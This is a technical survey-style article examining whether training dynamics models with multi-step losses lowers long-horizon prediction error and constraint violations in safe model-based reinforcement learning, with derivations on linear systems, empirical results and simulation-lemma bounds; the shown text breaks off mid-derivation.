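# Whether lower long-horizon prediction error yields fewer constraint violations in model-based reinforcement learning

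## The claim and the quantities it connects

In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns to predict how its environment responds to its actions, then uses the predictions to choose actions that earn reward. In many applications the agent must also respect a safety limit. A delivery robot, for example, should arrive without running into anyone. Predictions tend to get worse the further ahead they reach, and one remedy is to train the predictor on sequences of many steps instead of single steps. The claim that better long-range predictions lead to fewer accidents seems plausible, but it links a training loss to accidents through several other quantities, some of which papers define in incompatible ways.

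### A robot among hazards

A common test case is PointGoal1, from the Safety Gym suite of simulated tasks. Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced the suite in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt and extended it as *Safety-Gymnasium*. A point robot moves on a flat plane with two controls, one for driving and one for turning. It has to reach a goal circle, which moves to a new location each time the robot arrives. The plane also has eight hazards, which are circles on the ground that the robot can drive across. The simulator randomises the layout before every episode, so the robot can't rely on a memorised route.

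*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026) uses this task with hazards 0.2 metres in radius, a goal 0.3 metres in radius and episodes of at most 1,000 steps. The robot receives 12 readings of its own motion and has three simulated lidars, which measure how close the goal, the hazards and a harmless vase are in each of 16 directions. Its reward at each step is the decrease in its distance to the goal, plus a bonus of 1 when it arrives.

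The simulator returns a safety cost separate from the reward. By default, this cost is 1 for every step the robot spends in a hazard and 0 for every other step. Reward and cost conflict whenever a hazard lies on the direct line to the goal.

The usual formal statement of such a problem is the constrained Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states $s$, a set of actions $a$, a rule $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ for how the state changes, a reward $r$, a cost $c$ and a limit $d$. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions. Over an episode of $T$ steps the task is

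$$\max_\pi \; J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t\Big] \le d .$$

The agent must maximize its average total reward while keeping its average total cost at or below $d$. Ray and colleagues set $d = 25$ for episodes of 1,000 steps. Ji and colleagues write the same problem with discounting, so that later costs count for less, and allow several costs, each with its own threshold.

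A limit on expected total cost is a fairly weak notion of safety, because it applies only to an average. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three levels of safety. A hard constraint must hold at every step, and a probabilistic constraint must hold with at least a stated probability. A limit on expected total cost belongs to the lowest level, where the method only encourages safe behaviour.

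### What papers count as a violation

Suppose two robots each run 100 episodes under a limit of 25, and any contact with a hazard counts as a violation. Robot A enters a hazard in every episode and spends 20 steps inside. Robot B avoids hazards in 95 episodes but gets stuck in one for 600 steps in each of the other five.

| Measure | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cumulative cost per episode | 20 | 30 |
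| Excess over the limit of 25 | 0 | 5 |
| Violation rate (share of episodes with any contact) | 100% | 5% |

Robot A satisfies the constraint in the constrained decision process and robot B does not, but robot B has fewer accidents. A method can therefore improve safety on one measure and worsen it on another, even when both are calculated correctly.

Published papers also measure violations differently. Ray and colleagues divide an agent's excess over the limit by that of an agent trained without constraints, so a score of 1 means the agent exceeds the limit by as much as one that ignores hazards. *Safe CoR* (2024), a paper on combining imitation with constrained learning, counts a violation when the agent enters a hazard zone or hits an obstacle. It gives its limit for the goal task as 0.025, which is 25 divided by 1,000, so this is probably the usual limit of 25 expressed per step. In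 Younger's experiments, an episode ends at the first violation. The violation rate is therefore the share of episodes that fail, and an episode's cumulative cost cannot exceed 1, so comparing it with a limit of 25 is meaningless.

The number of violations also depends on when they are counted. An agent that learns by trial and error may drive through hazards thousands of times during training, yet commit no violations by the end. Ray and colleagues therefore also report a cost rate, which is the total cost during training divided by the total number of training steps. Under their limit, a run that met the constraint on average would have a rate of at most 0.025. They concede that the rate can hide instability, since a run that alternates between very safe and very dangerous behaviour may have the same rate as a steady one. Agents that learn offline, from a fixed log of past behaviour, do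 not explore during training, so only their violations after training can be counted.

### Models, rollouts and planners

A dynamics model is a learned function $\hat f_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$ that predicts the next state from the current state and action: $\hat s_{t+1} = \hat f_\theta(s_t, a_t)$. Some models output a probability distribution over next states instead of a single prediction. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), describes the basic training loop as alternating between acting in the environment to collect data, updating the model on that data, and updating the policy using the model.

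To predict more than one step ahead, the agent feeds the model's prediction back in as the next input, along with the next action, and repeats. The resulting chain of predicted states is called a rollout. *A Multi-step Loss Function for Robust Learning of the Dynamics* (Benechehab, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons why error compounds over a rollout. The error in each prediction carries into the next, and the model was trained on real states but now receives its own slightly wrong predictions, a kind of input it was not trained on.

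Suppose each prediction adds at most 1 centimetre of new error to the robot's position. If old error carries over unchanged, the forecast can be off by up to 20 centimetres after 20 steps, which is the radius of a hazard. If each step also increases the existing error by 10%, the bound after 20 steps is 57 centimetres.

An agent can use rollouts in two main ways. In model predictive control (MPC), it plans afresh at every step. From the current state it searches for a sequence of $H$ actions that solves, in the version of Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2020) in *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method*,

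$$\max_{a_0,\dots,a_{H-1}} \sum_{j=0}^{H-1} \gamma^j\, r(\hat s_{j+1}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat s_{j+1} = \hat f_\theta(\hat s_j, a_j), \quad c(\hat s_{j+1}) = 0 ,$$

where $\hat s_0$ is the current state and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. The agent executes only the first action, observes where it has ended up, and plans again. The search itself is often a matter of sampling. The cross-entropy method, for instance, draws many random action sequences, keeps the best, draws new ones near those, and repeats. Every state in the constraint above carries a hat. The requirement of zero cost looks stricter than an average limit of 25, but it applies to imagined states. As Younger puts it, such a planner "enforces safety in the learned model rather than in the environment."

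The other way is to learn a policy inside the model. The policy trains on rollouts and then picks actions without using the model. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Towards Safe World Models* that such a policy can keep biases it learned from the rollouts. Zanger, Daaboul and Zöllner (2021), in *Safe Continuous Control with Constrained Model-Based Policy Optimization*, train a constrained policy this way and cut rollouts short where the model seems unreliable.

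Judging where a model is unreliable usually takes an ensemble: several dynamics models that learn the same task separately. Liu and colleagues train $B$ networks on different subsets of the data and take their mean as the prediction and their variance as the uncertainty,

$$\bar s_{t+1} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \hat f_{\theta_b}(s_t, a_t), \qquad \mathrm{Var} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \big(\hat f_{\theta_b}(s_t, a_t) - \bar s_{t+1}\big)^2 .$$

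The networks should make similar predictions where data are plentiful, but their predictions can differ where data are scarce. The variance measures this difference rather than the prediction error, so it is low even for a wrong prediction if all the networks make the same error.

### The two losses

The standard way to fit a deterministic dynamics model is the one-step loss, the mean squared error on the next state over $N$ recorded transitions:

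$$L_1(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big\lVert s^{i}_{t+1} - \hat f_\theta(s^{i}_t, a^{i}_t) \big\rVert^2 .$$

Every input here is a real, recorded state, so the loss never registers what happens when the model runs on its own output. The multi-step loss does. Write $\hat f^{\,j}_\theta(s_t, a_{t:t+j-1})$ for the state that the model reaches after $j$ chained predictions from $s_t$ under the recorded actions. For a single recorded segment, Benechehab and colleagues define

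$$L_h(\theta) = \sum_{j=1}^{h} \alpha_j \big\lVert s_{t+j} - \hat f^{\,j}_\theta(s_t, a_{t:t+j-1}) \big\rVert^2, \qquad \sum_{j=1}^{h} \alpha_j = 1 ,$$

and training averages this over segments. With $h = 1$ it reduces to the one-step loss. The weights $\alpha_j$ set how much each distance into the future matters. Many earlier papers weighted all steps equally, whereas Benechehab and colleagues treat the weights as something to choose with care. Younger's loss has the same structure but works on a compressed encoding of the observations, with weights that can shrink geometrically for later steps.

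Benechehab and colleagues give a one-dimensional example of training on both one-step and two-step prediction errors. Let the model be $\hat s_{t+1} = \theta s_t$, so its two-step prediction is $\theta^2 s_t$. If $\theta$ is off by a small amount $\delta$, the one-step prediction changes by $\delta s_t$ and the two-step prediction by about $2\theta\delta s_t$. Because $\theta$ affects both errors, the best compromise between them depends on how the loss weights each one.

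Training backpropagates through the whole chain of predictions, so it can adjust an early prediction to improve a later one. Some older methods only add the model's predicted states to the training inputs as fixed data, which ignores how later predictions depend on earlier ones. Backpropagating through the chain takes more computation, and *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (2021) notes that this computation grows linearly with the chain's length. Both losses evaluate the model on logged actions, which may be quite unlike the actions a planner later considers.

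### Three horizons, often one letter

Three different lengths have now come up, and they need separate symbols.

- The loss horizon $h$ is the number of chained predictions in the training loss.
- The evaluation horizon $k$ is the number of steps ahead at which someone measures prediction error on test data. Let $E_k$ be the average squared distance between $s_{t+k}$ and $\hat f^{\,k}_\theta(s_t, a_{t:t+k-1})$ over test segments.
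- The planning horizon $H$ is the number of steps that the planner or policy learner simulates.

The training horizon $h$, the evaluation horizon $k$ and the planning horizon $H$ are distinct from one another and from the episode length $T$. A researcher might train with $h = 5$, report the error at $k = 50$ and plan with $H = 15$. An improvement in $E_{50}$ would then concern forecasts 50 steps ahead, but the planner only forecasts 15 steps ahead.

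Papers use different notation for horizons, which makes the quantities easy to confuse. In *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*, $H$ is the loss horizon. Brunke and colleagues use $H$ for the planning horizon, and Benechehab and colleagues use it for the length of the decision problem. Liu and colleagues write $T$ for the planning horizon. Younger plans over $N$ steps and trains on windows of $N+1$ transitions, so lengthening the planning horizon also lengthens the loss horizon. This is a sensible engineering choice because the model is trained at about the range the planner needs, but an experiment that varies $N$ in such a system changes both horizons together and cannot separate their effects.

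### The claim as four links

With these terms the expectation breaks into four separate claims:

1. Training with a multi-step loss gives a lower long-horizon error $E_k$ than training with the one-step loss.
2. A lower $E_k$ gives better estimates of what an action sequence will cost.
3. Better cost estimates lead the planner to safer plans.
4. Safer plans give fewer violations when the agent acts in the real environment and responds to what happens.

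Only the first is purely about prediction, so it can be checked on test data without running an agent. Relating prediction error to cost also requires a cost function $c$. For a given action sequence, the predicted cost is $\hat C = \sum_j c(\hat s_{t+j})$ and the true cost is $C = \sum_j c(s_{t+j})$, with both sums over the $H$ steps of the plan. The agent often has to learn $c$ as well. Liu and colleagues train a classifier to tell safe states from unsafe ones, and Younger trains a network to estimate the distance to the nearest violation. An error in either can make $\hat C$ wrong even when the predicted states are right.

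A planner uses cost estimates to choose among many candidate plans. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with two routes past a fire. The shorter one earns more reward but may run through the flames, and an error in the dynamics model can make it look safe. A planner that relies on the forecast then takes the shorter route. The estimate that matters is the one for the chosen plan, and the average error over recorded data may be a poor guide to its accuracy.

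Replanning complicates the last link. An MPC agent executes only the first action of each plan and then replans, so a bad forecast for step 15 does harm only if it changes the action at step 1, or if the robot discovers the error too late to brake. Wang and colleagues give a hypothetical example of late discovery, in which a robot loses track of an obstacle hidden from view, predicts a clear path, and has too little time to stop because of a delay in execution. They hold that predictive accuracy alone cannot establish safety. Wei and colleagues discuss the corresponding problem for reward, known as objective mismatch, in which an accurate model does not guarantee good decisions.

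The four tendencies do not by themselves establish that multi-step training reduces violations. Multi-step training could reduce average error without improving the few forecasts that determine whether a collision occurs. The first claim would then hold, but the number of violations would not change. Violations can also fall for reasons outside the chain, such as a larger ensemble or a wider safety margin around each hazard. If an experiment changes both the loss and the margin but reports only the violation rate, its results cannot show which change caused a reduction.

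## When multi-step training lowers long-horizon error

Multi-step training lowers long-horizon error when the model is wrong in some way that more data cannot fix. If a one-step model can represent the environment exactly and observes its full state, training it on longer chains of predictions makes its long forecasts slightly worse, even though the training loss then resembles long-horizon error.

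### Three predictors of a linear system

Somalwar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control*, work out the comparison for linear systems, where the errors have exact formulas. In the notation used so far, their system is

$$s_{t+1} = A s_t + B a_t + w_t, \qquad o_t = C s_t + v_t .$$

The matrices $A$ and $B$ determine how the current state and action affect the next state. The process noise $w_t$ is a random disturbance that changes the state. The learner receives only the observation $o_t$, which may omit part of the state and may contain sensor noise $v_t$, a measurement error that doesn't affect the state. The system is stable, so the effect of any disturbance fades over time.

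The learner gets one recording of $N$ steps under random actions. It must then predict the next $H$ observations from the current observation and the next $H$ actions. Somalwar and colleagues use the same $H$ for the loss, the evaluation and later the planner, so $h = k = H$ here. They compare three predictors:

- The one-step predictor fits a single linear map to the next observation by least squares, then applies it repeatedly.
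- The direct predictor fits a separate linear map for each of the $H$ steps. It never takes its own prediction as an input.
- The multi-step-loss predictor has the same few coefficients as the one-step predictor, but chooses them to minimise the error over the whole $H$-step rollout.

Only the multi-step-loss predictor corresponds to the loss $L_h$. Papers often call the direct predictor "multi-step" too, so results about one are easily mistaken for results about the other. For example, *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (Asadi, Kim and colleagues, 2019) made an early case for direct prediction in reinforcement learning and reported better action selection than with a one-step model.

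### Full observation favours the one-step predictor

Suppose first that the observation is the full state. Somalwar and colleagues call this setting well-specified, because some choice of coefficients reproduces the true dynamics. All three predictors approach that choice as the data grow. The process noise sets a floor on the error, and the predictors differ only in their excess error above it, which shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. For large $N$ the excess is approximately

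$$\text{one-step:}\quad \frac{1}{N}\,\mathrm{tr}\Big(\Gamma\big((M_{1} + d_a I_H)\otimes I\big)\Gamma^\top\Big),$$

$$\text{direct:}\quad \frac{1}{N}\,\mathrm{tr}\Big(\Gamma\big((M_{D} + H d_a I_H)\otimes I\big)\Gamma^\top\Big).$$

Here $\Gamma$ spreads each disturbance over the later steps it affects, and $d_a$ is the number of controls. $M_1$ and $M_D$ are $H \times H$ matrices of weights that depend on how quickly the effect of the system's past fades. The product with the identity matrix $I$ repeats those weights for every dimension of the state.

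The action term is $d_a$ for the one-step predictor and $H d_a$ for the direct predictor. The extra factor of $H$ comes from the number of coefficients each predictor estimates. For a robot with two controls and a horizon of 20 steps, the one-step predictor estimates two action coefficients for each quantity it predicts. The direct predictor estimates 40 for each of its 20 forecasts, or 800 in total, and each one adds some estimation noise. Many of these coefficients are unnecessary, since the action at step 15 cannot affect the state at step 3, but Somalwar and colleagues let the direct predictor fit them anyway, for simplicity. Fixing the unnecessary ones at zero would still leave 420.

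The multi-step-loss predictor avoids this problem but still does no better than the one-step predictor. Under Gaussian noise, one-step least squares uses all the information in the data about $A$ and $B$, so for large $N$ no other loss can estimate them more precisely. The multi-step loss fits the same coefficients to targets further ahead, which have accumulated more noise. Somalwar and colleagues prove that its excess error lies between those of the other two predictors, though it may equal either.

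A scalar system without actions shows the size of the effect. Let $s_{t+1} = \lambda s_t + w_t$, with unit noise variance and $H = 2$. The one-step estimate of $\lambda$ has variance $(1-\lambda^2)/N$ and the state has variance $1/(1-\lambda^2)$, so the excess error one step ahead is their product, $1/N$. The two-step prediction is $\hat\lambda^2 s_t$. Squaring multiplies a small error in $\hat\lambda$ by about $2\lambda$, so the excess error two steps ahead is $4\lambda^2/N$. The direct predictor has the same one-step error but estimates a separate coefficient for two steps, which gives an excess error of $(1+3\lambda^2)/N$ there.

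| Predictor | Total excess error | At $\lambda = 0.5$ | As $\lambda \to 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | $(1+4\lambda^2)/N$ | $2.0/N$ | $5/N$ |
| Multi-step loss | $\dfrac{1+12\lambda^2+12\lambda^4}{(1+4\lambda^2)N}$ | $2.375/N$ | $5/N$ |
| Direct | $(2+3\lambda^2)/N$ | $2.75/N$ | $5/N$ |

These differences are small. At $\lambda = 0.5$ with 100 data points, the total error is about 2.270 for the one-step predictor and 2.278 for the direct predictor, and 2.25 of each is the noise floor. Longer horizons and more controls widen the gap, while more data narrows it.

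The gap also closes as $\lambda$ approaches 1, but only in scalar systems. Somalwar and colleagues simulated a system with two state variables, one decaying at a rate $\lambda$ of 0.5, 0.75 or 0.9 and the other always at 0.75. With $H = 5$ and results averaged over 2,500 datasets of up to 3,000 steps, they found the predicted order at every value of $\lambda$, and the gap did not shrink as $\lambda$ rose.

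### Partial observation reverses the order

If the sensor is noisy, or shows a robot's position but not its velocity, all three predictors still treat the latest observation as the full state, so no choice of coefficients is correct. Somalwar and colleagues call this setting misspecified. Each predictor has some error that more data can't remove. This error is lowest for the direct predictor and highest for the one-step predictor, though ties are possible.

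The proof is for unlimited data, where the direct predictor is the best linear map from the current observation to the next $H$ observations. The multi-step-loss predictor is the best such map that can be produced by rolling out a single one-step map. The one-step predictor is also rolled out from a one-step map, but its coefficients minimise only the first-step error.

Sensor noise in a scalar system makes the mechanism visible. Let the state decay by 10% a step, and let sensor noise account for 20% of the variance of the readings. After a reading of 10, the best linear estimate of the current state is 8, and the best forecast for the next reading is $0.9 \times 8 = 7.2$. The one-step predictor therefore learns a coefficient of 0.72, which is right for one step. In a rollout, however, it treats its own forecast as another noisy reading and discounts it again at every step. With unlimited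 data the forecasts after a reading of 10 are as follows:

| Predictor | 1 step ahead | 2 steps ahead | 5 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct (best linear forecast) | 7.2 | 6.5 | 4.7 |
| One-step loss | 7.2 | 5.2 | 1.9 |
| Two-step loss | 7.8 | 6.1 | 2.9 |

Training on two steps raises the coefficient from 0.72 to 0.78, which improves the forecasts at two and five steps but worsens the forecast at one step. A single coefficient cannot be accurate at every horizon, and the loss determines the horizons at which it is inaccurate.

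The one-step predictor may also err in the other direction. In one of Somalwar and colleagues' examples, a two-variable system decays at a rate of 0.9, but the one-step coefficient converges to 0.99, so the rollout decays much more slowly than the system. A predictor with memory of earlier observations could recover some of the hidden state, but Somalwar and colleagues consider only predictors without memory.

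Their simulations agree with the theory here too. When the predictors could see only one of the two variables, through a noisy sensor, the direct predictor had the lowest error at all three decay rates and the one-step predictor had the highest. They also tested a nonlinear system in which the square of one variable drives the other, using 300 data points and horizons from 5 to 25. With full observation, which here included the squared term, the one-step predictor was the most accurate. When they hid all but one variable and added sensor noise, the order reversed. The test is small, but it suggests that the distinction between full and partial observation also matters in at least some nonlinear systems.

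### Forecast accuracy and control cost

Somalwar and colleagues then used each predictor for model predictive control with a planning horizon of 20. The controller minimised the sum of squared observations and squared actions, a measure of performance with no constraint to violate.

In a linear system with a quadratic cost, with full observation and $\lambda = 0.9$, the control cost approached its optimum faster for the one-step predictor than for the multi-step-loss predictor. The paper's theorem predicts this ordering, up to a term that shrinks exponentially as the planning horizon grows. Surprisingly, the direct predictor had the least accurate forecasts of the three, yet its control cost also fell faster than that of the multi-step-loss predictor. The theorem does not cover the direct predictor, so this second result is experimental and has no proof.

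Partial observation had more drastic effects. At $\lambda = 0.75$ only the direct predictor gave a stable controller, and with either of the others the control cost grew without limit. At $\lambda = 0.6$ the one-step predictor failed to stabilise the system when data were scarce. Somalwar and colleagues give two reasons for the direct predictor's advantage. Its lower error brings the controller closer to the one that true predictions would give. Errors many steps ahead also come mostly from the system's slowest-decaying motions, which a controller must get right to keep the system stable. They did not count violations in their experiments, but an unstable robot would presumably break any limit on its position eventually.

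### Trajectory-based models

Evidence on this question from neural networks came well before the linear theory. Lambert, Wilcox and colleagues (2020) proposed a trajectory-based model in *Learning Accurate Long-term Dynamics for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. Given the current state, the controller's parameters and a number of steps $j$, the model predicts the state $j$ steps ahead in a single pass. It takes no actions as input, because the controller's parameters and the state already determine them.

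Lambert and colleagues tested trajectory-based models on a simulated cart-pole, a simulated robot arm, and both simulated and real quadrotors. The models were less accurate than one-step models for forecasts of under about 25 steps, but at long horizons their squared error was up to ten times lower. The comparison favored the one-step models, which were given the actions taken instead of having to compute them from their own predicted states. The real quadrotor results are weaker evidence, because the researchers had only 16 flights and tested on the same flights they trained on.

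Multi-step training also improved forecasts of total reward. On the cart-pole, their mean squared error was 0.010, compared with 0.057 for the better of two one-step methods. On the arm, it was 0.005, compared with 0.072.

It is hard to say how much of this comes from predicting many steps at once, because the trajectory-based model also has different inputs and gets far more training examples from the same data. Every pair of states in a recording can be a training example, so the number of examples grows with $L^2$ for a recording of $L$ steps. The result therefore shows what direct prediction can achieve for a known family of controllers, but it is weak evidence about the loss $L_h$.

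Lambert and colleagues also used both kinds of model to plan on the cart-pole, in 25 trials. When the agent planned once at the start and then followed the plan, it earned more reward with the trajectory-based model than with the one-step model. The agent performed best when it used the one-step model and replanned at every step. Planning evidently required less long-range accuracy when the plan was corrected often.

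### Measurements on learned world models

Recent work tests the loss itself on larger networks. *Robotic World Model* (2025) introduced a recurrent dynamics model for a four-legged robot. The model receives 32 steps of history and is trained on its own predictions over 8 steps. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, rebuilt this model and compared training on rollouts with training on one-step targets. Singh used ten 20-second recordings, about 0.13% as much data as the original model used, and held out each recording in turn to test the model on it.

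At 368 steps, the error after one-step training was 5.9 times the error after rollout training, and rollout training did better on all ten recordings. One step ahead, one-step training did slightly better on short test windows, but on only six of the ten recordings. The factor of 5.9 needs some care because the one-step model's forecast could by then be worse than predicting the average state. On one pair of held-out recordings, its normalised error was 3.8, compared with 0.94 for predicting the average state and 0.54 for the rollout-trained model. The advantage of rollout training was also smallest within the eight steps used in training, and 368 steps is 3.7 times as far as the original method simulates when it trains a policy.

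Singh used the same rollout training on a transformer and a simple feedforward network, but both still did worse than predicting the average. Both networks were untuned and tested on only four trajectories.

A larger contrast in loss horizon comes from Li, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Myopic World Models*. Their main proposal is a direct predictor, but they also retrained an existing recurrent model of a simulated humanoid, changing only its longest training horizon from 3 steps to 100. The training data came mostly from a skilled policy. They then tested both versions on similar behaviour and on random actions, with these mean squared errors in normalised units:

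| Steps ahead | Similar actions, trained to 3 | Similar actions, trained to 100 | Random actions, trained to 3 | Random actions, trained to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| 200 | 0.89 | 0.35 | 0.97 | 0.66 |

Long-horizon training more than doubled the one-step error but reduced the error at every longer horizon tested. At 100 steps, the error fell by 61% on behaviour like the training data but by only 21% on random actions. The 21% figure may be the better estimate of what a planner would gain, because planners also try unfamiliar actions. Li and colleagues did not test planning or control.

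The humanoid simulator is deterministic and the model receives joint positions and velocities, so sensor noise and hidden state are unlikely to explain the improvement. The more likely reason is that the network is too limited to fit every transition perfectly. The one-step loss gives equal weight to equal errors on different transitions, even though some errors grow over a rollout and others fade. Li and colleagues point out that the gradient of a long-horizon loss weights each transition by its effect on the final prediction, so training reduces the errors that most affect predictions at that horizon. Somalwar and colleagues find no benefit for a linear model that can fit the dynamics exactly, because fitting one transition better doesn't require fitting another worse.

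The loss has even more error to correct in chaotic systems, where small errors grow quickly. *Rollout-Decoded Reconstruction for Long-Horizon Prediction in Latent World Models* (2026) compares two models with 193,568 parameters each on such a system. With training on decoded rollouts, the forecast error took 6.90 time units to cross a fixed threshold, compared with 3.77 without it. Both figures are averages over 64 held-out trajectories and three training runs.

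The loss of short-range accuracy also has a plausible cause. Suppose the model's rollout has drifted 5 centimetres to the left of the recorded path. The multi-step loss still compares the next prediction with the next recorded position, so the model learns to add a 5-centimetre move to the right that no action caused. *RoboWorld* (2026) makes this objection to training video models on their own output, because the recorded action no longer matches the state it acts on and the resulting transitions conflict with the real dynamics.

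Lengthening rollouts during training or mixing training methods can reduce the conflict. In *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026), a model that moved from short to long training rollouts accumulated error more slowly on 3,000 held-out rollouts than one trained only on 8-step rollouts. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) found that a mixed training scheme preserved more image detail over 100 steps than purely recursive training, though this was a visual comparison of a few examples.

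### Conditions for a lower long-horizon error

Process noise can favour the one-step loss because it accumulates in distant targets, making them a less efficient source of information about the dynamics. Sensor noise can favour the multi-step loss, which partly corrects the bias that appears when the model applies one-step coefficients repeatedly. Benechehab, Paolo and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-timestep Models for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, likewise saw the clearest long-range gains with noisy observations. Hidden state has a similar effect to sensor noise, unless the model can use its history to infer the missing information. The multi-step loss also has an advantage when the network can't fully represent the dynamics or training doesn't fit it well.

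The amount of data matters most when the model can represent the true dynamics exactly. The one-step loss then makes better use of a small dataset, but its advantage fades as the data grow. If the model cannot represent the dynamics, the one-step predictor converges to a biased limit, so more data do not close its gap with the multi-step predictor. Singh's result suggests that scarce data alone do not make the one-step loss preferable for neural networks, since rollout training gave lower long-horizon error with only 200 seconds of recordings.

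The robot among hazards appears to meet the conditions under which multi-step training helps, because its lidar shows only part of the state and its neural network dynamics model can only approximate what happens next. A multi-step loss should therefore lower the model's error at 50 or 100 steps, but it is less certain to do so at the 10 or 15 steps that a planner might use. In Lambert and colleagues' experiments, multi-step training began to lower error only after about 25 steps, while in Li and colleagues' it did so before 16.

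## How prediction error becomes an error in predicted cost

Lower long-horizon prediction error helps safety only if it makes predicted costs more accurate. The link between the two errors is easiest to study for a fixed policy, because no planner is searching for action sequences whose cost the model underestimates. In that case, the error in predicted cost has an upper bound that shrinks with the prediction error, but the bound is often too high to be useful. Average squared error also leaves out much of what determines whether a forecast misses a collision.

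### The simulation lemma for cost

Let $J_c$ be the policy's expected discounted cost in the real environment and $\hat J_c$ its expected discounted cost in the model:

$$J_c = \mathbb{E}_{\pi,\,p}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t c_t\Big], \qquad \hat J_c = \mathbb{E}_{\pi,\,\hat p}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t c_t\Big].$$

Here $p(s' \mid s,a)$ is the true probability of moving to state $s'$, and $\hat p(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability in the model. Each step costs between 0 and $c_{\max}$, so neither total can exceed $c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Assume for now that the model has the correct starting state and the correct cost function. The model's error at a given state and action is the total variation distance,

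$$D(s,a) = \tfrac12 \sum_{s'} \big| p(s' \mid s,a) - \hat p(s' \mid s,a) \big| ,$$

which is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no outcome in common.

The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, turns this one-step error into a bound on the error in a policy's value. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) proves a version for cost. The paper considers policies trained in a simulator, but the proof also applies to a learned model.

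Suppose the model generates the first $j$ transitions of an episode and the real environment generates the rest. Call the expected cost of this mixed episode $J^{(j)}$. With $j=0$ it equals $J_c$, and as $j$ grows it approaches $\hat J_c$. Raising $j$ by one replaces a single real transition with a modelled one. The costs before that transition stay the same, and the later costs change only because the robot may land in a different state. If $V(s)$ is the expected discounted cost of continuing from $s$ in the real environment, then

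$$J^{(j)} - J^{(j+1)} = \gamma^{j+1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s_j,a_j)\big], \qquad \delta(s,a) = \sum_{s'}\big(p(s' \mid s,a)-\hat p(s' \mid s,a)\big)V(s').$$

Adding these differences over all $j$ gives the exact cost error:

$$J_c - \hat J_c = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat d}\big[\delta(s,a)\big],$$

where $\hat d$ is the distribution of states and actions that the policy visits in the model, with later steps discounted. Since $V$ lies between 0 and $c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, the size of $\delta$ is at most $D(s,a)\,c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Writing $\varepsilon$ for the average of $D$ under $\hat d$, we get

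$$\big| J_c - \hat J_c \big| \;\le\; \frac{\gamma\, c_{\max}\, \varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ comes from summing the errors over all steps. The other comes from the cost that a single wrong transition can add over the rest of the episode.

With $\gamma = 0.99$, $c_{\max} = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound is $0.99 \times 0.01 / 0.01^2 = 99$, and the largest possible discounted cost is 100. A model with an average error of 1% could therefore mispredict the discounted cost by almost its full range. If the limit on discounted cost is 25 and the model predicts 5, the bound guarantees compliance only when the average error is below about 0.002.

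An error of 99 can occur. Suppose the model predicts that the robot's first move takes it to open floor, where it stays, but the move actually takes it into a hazard, where it gets stuck. The model gets the first transition completely wrong and all the others right. The first step has a weight of 0.01 in the discounted average, so $\varepsilon = 0.01$, but the predicted cost is 0 and the true cost is 99.

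The bound is smaller if the error is small in every state, not just on average. In *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024), Lobel and Parr point out that the usual proof adds another 1% of misplaced probability at every step, so the total eventually exceeds 100%. They instead track how much the true and predicted distributions still overlap. After 100 steps the overlap is at least $0.99^{100}$, or 37%. Their bound for the same numbers is 49.7, and they show that no bound of this kind can be smaller. The worst case for cost is a robot that stays stuck in a hazard while the model gives it a 1% chance of escaping at each step.

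The average in the lemma also depends on which policy the robot runs, and test data usually come from a different one. Wei and colleagues quote a version of the lemma for this case. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of the difference between distributions, and adds a term for the difference between the two policies. Multi-step training does not reduce this term. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and costs of at most 1, a policy divergence of one millionth adds 28 to the bound.

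Errors in a learned cost function raise this bound less. If the learned cost is off by 0.01 on average, the bound rises by only $0.01/(1-0.99) = 1$, because a wrong cost at one step doesn't change the states that follow. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) draws the same conclusion about learned rewards.

### Smooth costs and errors at each step ahead

Total variation is a poor measure for deterministic models. If the environment and the model each produce a single next state, the distance is 1 whenever the two states differ, whether by a millimetre or ten metres. Almost every neural network prediction then counts as completely wrong, and the bound above becomes 9,900.

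A more useful bound takes account of how far apart the states are, but it requires a smooth cost. Suppose there is a constant $L$ such that $|c(s)-c(s')| \le L\lVert s-s'\rVert$ for any two states. For a fixed sequence of actions from a known starting state,

$$\big|J_c-\hat J_c\big| \;\le\; \sum_{k\ge1}\gamma^k\,\big|c(s_k)-c(\hat s_k)\big| \;\le\; L\sum_{k\ge1}\gamma^k\,\lVert s_k-\hat s_k\rVert .$$

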